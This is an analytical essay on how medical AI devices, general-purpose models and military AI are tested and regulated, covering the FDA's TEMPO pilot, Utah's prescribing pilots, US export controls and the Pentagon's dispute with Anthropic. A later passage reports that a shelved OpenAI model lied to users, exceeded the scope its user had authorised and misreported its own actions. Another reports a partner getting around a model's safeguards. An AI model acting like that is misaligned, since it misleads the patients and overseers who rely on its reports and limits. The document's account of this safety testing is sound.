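The FDA had admitted four companies to its TEMPO pilot for digital health devices by 21 August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. Dexcom combines glucose readings with AI advice, and SonderMind offers an app to use alongside treatment for depression or anxiety. Cadence and Limbic both use generative AI, Becker's reports. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot.

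Limbic's Unpacked is the clearest case of generative AI treating patients. People with depression or anxiety talk by phone to an AI voice agent, which leads them through cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, describes how it works. One group of programs screens what the patient says before a general-purpose language model responds, and another checks the draft reply before the patient hears it. Clinicians employed by Limbic's care organisation supervise every patient and can take over. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and patients over 80 with signs of frailty.

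Limbic has published more evidence than the other participants. In a randomised study, 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, a plain language model, or a language model inside Limbic's system. Twenty-two clinicians, who did not know which was which, scored the transcripts on a standard scale of therapists' competence. Limbic's system averaged 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the plain models, and also outscored the human therapists. The study did not measure whether anyone's depression improved, which is the main thing the pilot's data should show.

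Limbic's safety screen, which detects suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse, is less reassuring, with an F1 score of 0.69. This score combines the share of dangerous messages that the screen catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the screen would miss about 31% of dangerous messages. Limbic may have tuned it to catch more by accepting extra false warnings, and clinicians also review sessions. But even if suicidal patients are excluded at the start, a patient with depression can become suicidal during treatment.

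Cadence's HypertensionOS proposes starting or changing blood-pressure drugs, and a clinician decides whether to prescribe them. Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026) describes the product's treatment logic as a fixed protocol with rule-based safety checks, so any generative AI in the product presumably does other work. Cadence (2026) refers only to "AI-assisted functionality". The company makes the software, runs the care service and employs the clinicians who approve the proposals. That could mean problems are reported faster, but the clinicians are not independent reviewers, because their employer gains from the device.

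An earlier study of Cadence's care programme shows a weakness in data from ordinary care. Among 23,638 patients, the share whose blood pressure met its target rose from 21.5% to 36.6%, but the study had no comparison group. People often enrol when their readings are unusually high, and such readings tend to fall whatever the treatment. The TEMPO notice calls for performance goals and a statistical plan but does not mention a comparison group. Without one, six-monthly reports could show patients steadily improving even if the device had no effect.

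### Utah's staged prescribing

Utah's pilots reduce supervision as the AI system builds a record. In October 2026, a system from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. An earlier pilot uses AI from another company, Doctronic, to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Utah can relax its own rules on medical practice, but it cannot waive federal device law.

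As a statistical rule of thumb, reviewers who find no serious error in *n* cases can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. A stage with no serious errors in 100 patients therefore rules out error rates above roughly 3%, and a stage with none in 500 rules out rates above 0.6%. The system could still make a serious error once in every 1,000 prescriptions, which may be acceptable for an acne cream but not for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

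In the first stage, the physician stops a bad prescription before anyone uses it, but in the second, a patient may have started the treatment before the physician looks. A simple count of patients can mislead, because the first 100 may include nobody who is pregnant, and doctors advise against some acne creams in pregnancy. Counting reviewed cases separately for each important group of patients would reduce that risk, much as the Doctronic pilot counts them by drug class.

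### Agreeing on updates in advance

Under US device law, the FDA reviews a product at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. For software that changes often, a predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review some changes before the maker makes them. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans appeared in 2020. Congress did not authorise them until December 2022.

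The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely risks and benefits. For example, a plan for a sepsis tool might let the maker retrain the model each year on records from new hospitals. The maker would have to show that the new version catches at least 80% of cases overall, and at least 75% in every age group, in a test set its engineers have not seen. A version that passes can go to hospitals without a new application. Any significant change outside the plan needs the usual review.

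The plan must also use the version the FDA reviewed as the baseline for every update, rather than the previous version. If the plan let each update catch one percentage point fewer cases than the last, a tool that caught 80% of cases could fall to 70% after ten updates without breaking the rules. Comparing every update with the reviewed version would limit the total loss to one point.

Change control plans reduce the harm from delay without lowering the standard for the first version, which makes them the least risky design considered here. They still depend on the company's honesty, because the company tests its own updates and normally no outsider checks the results before release. They also help little when a company wants to make a change that nobody foresaw.

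### Test environments and expiring approvals

Sometimes neither the maker nor the regulator knows which tests a product should have to pass. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency launched the AI Airlock in 2024 to work on such cases. Companies, health service staff and regulators try out a product together in simulated or controlled settings and look for gaps in the rules. In late 2024 the agency chose its first products, including software that uses generative AI to summarise radiology reports and a service that monitors other AI tools for declining performance.

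Joining the Airlock does not give a company the right to sell its product, so the scheme does not postpone any part of the required check. It makes requirements clearer, which Stern's research suggests can shorten later reviews. The Airlock takes only a few products at a time, but other makers can use its findings.

Expiring approvals address the separate risk that a company never finishes its research once it has permission to sell. Under a strict version in US law, a company selling certain animal drugs must first prove that the drug is safe but needs only a reasonable expectation that it works. The approval lasts one year, and the FDA can renew it up to four times. If the company has not proved that the drug works before the approval runs out, it loses the right to sell, and the FDA does not have to prove that the drug fails.

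A deadline of this kind gives companies a financial reason to finish follow-up studies. Suppose a medical AI tool earns a company $2 million a month, and the company thinks a follow-up study has an even chance of ending sales. With no deadline, each month of delay is worth $1 million on average, because the company keeps the full $2 million instead of an even chance of it. If approval expires after two years, a company without results by then earns nothing from the tool until it produces them.

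The threat works only if the regulator has enough staff to handle renewals, because companies will stop taking deadlines seriously if it has to keep extending them. Certificates under Europe's Medical Device Regulation last at most five years. When the regulation replaced the older directives, notified bodies could not re-examine existing devices in time, so in 2023 lawmakers extended many old certificates to the end of 2027 or 2028 to prevent shortages. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the five-year limit with periodic reviews.

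### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked whether generative AI devices in general should need less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance or a proposal to change policy, and it leaves open whether the agency already has the legal powers it would need.

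The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving general information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Recommending hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the software only gives information. Among actions the software takes without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

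According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the risk can also rise when the users are patients, who may be less able than doctors to spot a bad answer, or when a conversation gradually moves from general information to instructions. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower its risk rating. Sending everyone to the emergency department would not be a safe default either, because the FDA also counts needless escalation as harm.

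The FDA is considering tests for reviewing chatbots before sale, modelled on how physicians qualify. Like a doctor's exams, the tests would cover only a sample of cases, because nobody can test a chatbot on every question a patient might ask. The first stage would be a set of benchmarks covering ten areas, such as recognising an emergency, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and treating different groups of patients equally well. Makers would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

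The second stage would check the results under more realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, a maker might:

- run the software on records of past patients;
- run it silently alongside normal care and compare its outputs with what clinicians decide (the FDA calls this "shadow deployment");
- have trained actors play patients;
- ask independent clinicians to judge its answers in real cases;
- follow patients in a clinical study.

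The comparison with physicians has limits. A doctor who passes an exam has also spent years treating patients under supervision, while software may answer a hard exam question and then fail on an easy case worded differently. A fault in a widely used model can affect every hospital using it at once, far more patients than one doctor's bad habit would. Published exam questions can also end up in a model's training data, a problem the FDA acknowledges.

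The pass mark is also unsettled. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports that the agency might compare a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. The median standard is easier to defend when a patient would otherwise get no care than when a specialist is readily available.

The most consequential idea is to move some of the scrutiny to after sale. The FDA is considering "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" if the maker does more postmarket monitoring, which could include repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real outputs and watching for declining performance. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version in one group of patients, while monitoring can detect failures that nobody predicted.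 That is true, but monitoring detects a failure only after patients have been exposed to it. In terms of the break-even rule, monitoring shortens the time a bad tool stays in use but does not prevent its release.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts the FDA will make the trade readily. Existing guidance already allows the agency to authorise some devices while questions about effectiveness remain, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts among legal experts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. Covington points out that the FDA has not indicated how much evidence it would require at each part of the risk scale or how the scale fits the three existing device classes.

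*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments before the comment period closed on 19 October. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), groups representing doctors and hospitals want makers to be responsible for safety and performance because makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. That would spare small hospitals a job they cannot do well, but it would leave much of the monitoring to the party with the most to lose from bad results. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made AI guidance a priority for fiscal 2027. But key guidance took years to follow the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on an earlier generation of AI.

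### Models that teaching hospitals build themselves

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres both develop and use. He argues that the law should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts interviewed for the article supported the plan.

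The idea makes sense for large teaching hospitals, which have statisticians, ethics committees and the patient records needed for a silent trial, and can switch off their own models the same day. But a hospital's reviewers may be colleagues of the developers, and the hospital may save money if the model shortens patients' stays. A workable framework would therefore need an outside reviewer. It would also need a rule for sharing models between hospitals, because the accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model varied so much between sites that one hospital's good results should not count as approval for another. The idea would do little for small independent hospitals, which test their tools least and rarely build their own.

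### Do companies deliver the evidence later?

All the schemes that postpone evidence rely on someone producing it later. The longest record comes from the FDA's accelerated approval of medicines, which began in 1992. A drug for a serious disease can go on sale because it improves a measure, such as tumour size, that probably predicts a benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients do better.

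The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Many of these approvals were recent, but 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, including four with trials more than five years late. In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%), yet the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, sometimes based on other measures.

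Removing a drug that fails can take longer still. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A trial with about 1,700 women found in 2019 that it did not work. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, the company asked for a hearing, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval and simplifies withdrawal. Liu and colleagues also found that withdrawals had become faster over time, so the older cases may make the problem look worse than it is now.

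The record for devices is mixed. In 2015, GAO reported that companies had completed 20% of the 313 studies the FDA had required as a condition of approval since 2007. Another 72% were still in progress, and about a fifth of those were behind schedule, often because too few patients had enrolled. The FDA can also order a study after a device is on sale. Of 392 such orders since 2008, 88% were inactive, in some cases because companies had abandoned the product. An order can therefore lead a company to drop a doubtful device without anyone learning whether it was harmful.

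A deadline finally forced a decision on surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse. The FDA cleared the first such product in 2002 and, after many reports of injuries, ordered makers to study the risks in 2012. Most makers stopped selling the mesh, but a few did not. In 2016 the agency moved it into class III and gave the remaining makers a deadline to apply for premarket approval. It judged their evidence inadequate and, in April 2019, ordered them to stop selling the mesh. The deadline put the burden of proof on the makers, as an expiring approval would have done years earlier.

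Covid-19 antibody tests are the closest precedent for TEMPO, because the FDA also used enforcement discretion for them. In March 2020 it let companies sell tests that they had validated themselves, and many inaccurate ones went on sale. By May it was requiring companies to apply for authorisation within ten working days. Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the FDA officials responsible for devices and diagnostic tests, wrote in 2021 that the agency should not have let the tests be sold without its authorisation. The FDA is being much more cautious with TEMPO, choosing each participant and capping their number.

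The FDA could also end TEMPO permission more easily than it ended Makena's approval, because the device has no approval to revoke. But officials may hesitate to take a device away if patients depend on it by then, for example because they are partway through a course of therapy it provides. Based on the record, the FDA could improve TEMPO by requiring each study to start before patients use the device, and by setting a date on which permission ends unless the maker has filed an application.

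### Staged permission for weapons

Armed forces already field some equipment subject to conditions. The US Army, for instance, can issue a "conditional" release for equipment that has not met every requirement, with limits on its use and a plan for correcting the shortfalls. Software can be released in finer stages.

Silent testing would also work well for military systems. A target-recognition program could run on live drone video while soldiers choose targets without seeing its suggestions. Analysts would later compare its labels with what they had confirmed by other means. Under the rule of thumb from the Utah example, the program would have to label about 300 ambulances without a mistake for testers to be 95% confident that it mislabels fewer than 1% of them. Few missions record that many ambulances, so testers would have to stage some of the cases on a range. They could begin with prototypes,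 when faults are still cheap to correct.

Next, one unit might use the program in open desert, with a person selecting every target, before others use it near towns. A change control plan could speed up later updates. Engineers could teach the program to recognise new camouflage and release the update within days if it passed a fixed set of tests, including images of ambulances and farm vehicles. Adding a new type of target, moving to a different region or letting the program select targets itself would require a full review. Comparing each update with the version that testers originally approved would stop a series of small changes from adding up to a different weapon.

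Two features of the medical schemes are harder to copy in defence. TEMPO excludes devices with a potential for serious risk, so no attack drone could qualify for early use under the same rule. Hospitals can usually find out what happened to their patients, but an army may never learn whom a strike killed, which is another reason to field interceptors earlier than attack weapons.

The power to withdraw permission matters even more in defence, because the force that wants the weapon also collects the evidence about it. Waivers of the senior review required by Directive 3000.09 currently have no end date. They could be set to expire after six months unless testers from outside the unit's chain of command had reported on the weapon's errors. A commander could still act at once in an emergency, and testing would start while the weapon was in use.

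## Who checks general-purpose models before hospitals and armed forces use them?

Staged permission begins when a company or military programme submits a product for review, but general-purpose models often reach users without that step. A doctor can paste a patient's notes into a commercial chatbot and ask for a diagnosis, and a staff officer can give the same chatbot a list of units and ask for a battle plan. Medical device law depends on the purpose a maker claims for its product, and weapons law applies only to weapons. The developer sells its model as neither a medical device nor a weapon, so neither review is required.

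### One model in a hospital and a headquarters

Suppose a US developer releases a language model for general office work, and others then use it for riskier work. The table shows when a binding rule requires someone to check how well the model does the job.

| How people use the model | Binding check before use? |
|---|---|
| A doctor asks the developer's chatbot about a patient | No, if the developer claims no medical purpose |
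| A records company uses it to summarise patients' charts | Usually no |
| A company sells it to doctors as an adviser that lists treatment options and explains the basis for each | No, if it meets the four conditions for decision-support software |
| A company sells it as an alarm for sepsis | Yes, FDA review |
| An officer uses it to summarise reports or draft a supply plan | No |
| A headquarters uses it to rank targets for officers to approve | Unclear: lawyers disagree about legal review, and Directive 3000.09 applies only if the program is part of a weapon system |
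| A contractor builds it into a drone that selects its own targets | Yes: realistic tests, legal review and, unless exempt or waived, senior approval |

The same flaw could cause harm in every row of the table. If the model sometimes drops the word "not" from long documents, a nurse relying on its chart summary could give penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. A military headquarters could put a building that is "not in military use" on a target list. But only the makers of the sepsis alarm and the drone would have to satisfy an official reviewer.

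Military software needs security approval before it can run on the department's networks. That check covers whether an attacker could get in, not whether the model's plans are sound. The check also has to be quick to meet Hegseth's 30-day target for new commercial models.

Regulators have good reason to tie review to a claimed purpose, since nobody could test a general-purpose model for every job, and doctors have always been free to consult textbooks and search engines without asking the FDA. But unlike a textbook, a model can give an answer about a particular patient, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that doctors would miss many of its mistakes.

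The FDA has not settled which generative AI functions count as devices, and Covington points out that the agency's August discussion paper does not explain this. The FDA cleared one product, UpDoc, in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a language model that handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the treatment. The Medical Futurist found no language models on the FDA's list, so such clearances are at least rare and hard to identify.

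The EU's AI Act will close part of the gap. An organisation that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the duties of the system's maker. A hospital that turned a chatbot into a diagnostic tool could therefore take on those duties once they begin to apply to medical devices in August 2028.

### The FDA's idea of master files

A company that builds a medical product on someone else's model may not know how that model works, and according to MedTech Dive, the FDA may not either. To address this, the agency has suggested a voluntary "foundation model device master file." The developer of a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model that other companies build on, would send the FDA confidential information about it. With the developer's permission, a device company could then refer to the file in its own application, and FDA reviewers could read the file without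 revealing its contents to the device company.

Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares this to how the FDA treats gel capsules for medicines. The capsule's manufacturer may not want to share its recipe with a drug company, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess the drug. Innolitics reports that a model's file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different patient groups and the developer's promises to give notice of updates.

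Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device company would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. A file also would not help with a chatbot or chart summariser that the FDA never reviews. The agency acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks some might file anyway to attract medical customers, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users may not need those customers.

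Updates are harder to oversee. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the underlying model can affect when a device refuses to answer and which version is running. If the developer changes the model after the device company has tested its product, those tests no longer cover the version in use. The FDA has asked whether contracts and technical controls could prevent this.

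Innolitics proposed in 2024 that device companies repeat a performance test every night. If the test has 500 questions and the model normally answers 450 (90%) correctly, chance would typically move the nightly score by seven answers or fewer. A fall to 85% would mean 25 fewer correct answers and would stand out at once, but a fall to 89% would mean only five fewer and could go unnoticed for weeks.

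Armed forces also buy proprietary models whose inner workings they cannot inspect, and a similar confidential file would at least give military testers something to examine.

### Tests and pledges by developers

Developers run most of the checks on the models themselves. Before releasing a model, they typically test whether it will help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its users or exceeds its instructions.

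Safety tests can stop a release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its safety results. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and whether it reported its own actions accurately. Both matter in a hospital, where an assistant might open records nobody asked it to read, or wrongly tell a nurse it had ordered a blood test.

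OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had expected the model to be a major improvement in handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The cancellation is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on a bad result when the law doesn't require it. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged the results, and a rival with the same results could have released its model.

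Companies have followed through unevenly on pledges to test their models. From 2023, leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including having their models tested before release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, each scored at least 60%.

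A low score may mean that a company did the work but published nothing. Some promises were too vague to tell what would fulfil them, and the White House had not set up a way to monitor them. Another weakness is that safety reports can come out after a model's release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later.

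### The June order and the export-control letter

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that created a voluntary process for government testing of AI models. The National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order states that it does not authorise any licensing or preclearance requirement. It does not mention testing a model's medical advice or its judgement of targets.

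Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export controls. In a letter, it ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

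David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Neither side had published the evidence, so outsiders could not tell which account was right.

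Lawyers also disagree about the legal basis. Rozenshtein considers it plausible, at least for the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and for certain dangerous outputs. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a strained fit, partly because the Commerce Department has said that potential access to outputs that do not yet exist is not a release of technology. A company has few ways to challenge such a decision in court, because the export-control statute exempts it from the ordinary law on court review of agencies, although constitutional claims remain possible. The models returned on 1 July, after what the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) describes as negotiated commitments between the two sides.

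### Does this amount to licensing?

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 in June, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

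Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare. He had made the same argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step creates a licence, but that after the action against Anthropic no developer could treat a government request as optional. The Center leans towards the Democrats, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

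The administration rejects this description. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The order's text supports the official's statement, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons for a cautious launch.

The request to OpenAI may have worked like an order because refusing could have led to a much larger loss. Suppose a two-week delay costs a company $40 million and a forced shutdown would cost $400 million. The company does better to accept the delay whenever it thinks refusing carries more than a 10% chance of a shutdown. The shutdown of one competitor could easily raise its estimate above that. The company faces the same choice whether or not the government has a good reason for its request.

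Conner is therefore right about the effect, at least for the models released that summer. It is harder to know whether the practice has continued. The administration finished its framework at the end of July but has not published it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. The watchdog group Protect Democracy sued for the documents, but on 30 October the government withheld all 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Of the 30 records, 28 were messages to AI companies identifying partners cleared for early access to a model. The last is dated 17 September, so officials were still involved in choosing early users well after GPT-5.6.

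The government's testers may not be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carries a November Associated Press story that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre had begun reporting informally to a White House office.

### European duties and the Paris Call

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has legally required developers of general-purpose models to document new models and give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits. A European device maker therefore has a legal right to some of the information that a developer could put in an FDA master file. Submitting a master file is voluntary, and only the regulator would see the information in it.

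The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models have extra duties: they must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but developers do not need its approval before release. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to outside testing in most cases.

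These rules address large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. A developer could meet every rule with a model that was poor at recognising sepsis. A developer that sells a model to both armed forces and civilians must still follow the rules despite the Act's military exemption, but the Act does not require the armed forces to test the model.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, has no legal force. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Each company can therefore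 decide when outside testing is appropriate, and similar vagueness made the White House pledges hard to score.

### Can a supplier's contract replace public rules?

A supplier can refuse to allow a military use of AI even where no law restricts it. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 US defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused. On 3 March he formally declared its models a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered their removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

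Anthropic's position has some merit. A developer knows where its model is unreliable, and a contract can set limits that public rules do not. No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can waive the senior review that its own directive requires.

The Pentagon argues that elected governments and the law, not a company, should decide how armed forces fight. Its central point, as Eastman (2026) summarises it in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, is that the department need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. A commander who discovered mid-battle that a planning tool would not answer would be in danger. That concern justifies choosing another supplier, but it is a weaker reason for a label that also affects what other contractors buy. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic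 Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely.

Federal courts have reached different conclusions. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a court in California found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of that risk. The judges decided whether the law allowed the department to exclude the company and did not consider whether the two bans were wise.

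Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

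Whoever wins, a contract is a poor substitute for a public rule. Anthropic's terms ruled out two uses but did not require anyone to test how well Claude performed in the uses they allowed, such as planning. A supplier may be unable to see what happens on a classified network. It can also change its terms for commercial reasons, as Anthropic had already done, and a customer that dislikes the terms can switch to another supplier. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

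### Pressure as a third option

Informal pressure has become an alternative to law and pledges. The table compares all three, using Europe's duties on large models as the example of law.

| | European duties | US government requests | Company pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Lawmakers | Officials | The company |
| Can outsiders read it? | Yes | No | Usually, though it may be vague |
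| Cost of refusing | A fine or an order to withdraw the model | Unknown, possibly a shutdown | Criticism |
| Appeal | EU courts | None under the order | Not needed |

The clear advantage of pressure is speed. The Commerce Department had two models offline within hours, while the AI Act took more than three years to pass. If a model really could help an enemy disable hospitals, few people would want to wait for a legislature to act. Some secrecy is also reasonable, because a developer could train its model to pass a published test of hacking ability.

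Without published criteria, a developer cannot know what to fix, and the public has no way to tell whether officials acted for safety or out of a grudge. Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon, which made it harder to believe that the technical fault was the only reason for them. The James Madison Institute, which opposes government vetting of models, warns that officials who can block a developer's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety. By contrast, when the FDA refused to exempt radiology software, it gave reasons that the company could answer.

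An appeal also has to be decided in time. The statute allowed Anthropic to challenge the supply-chain label, but the court ruled about three weeks after the 180-day deadline for removing the company's products.

Several critics of the present arrangement want oversight to have a firmer basis in law. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the June order laid the foundations of a workable scheme but should have made it mandatory. Days before the export-control letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

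Congress could keep the tests secret under such a law. A reviewer of AI models could keep sensitive evidence classified, as DOT&E does, and show it only to a judge, while publishing its standards and decisions.
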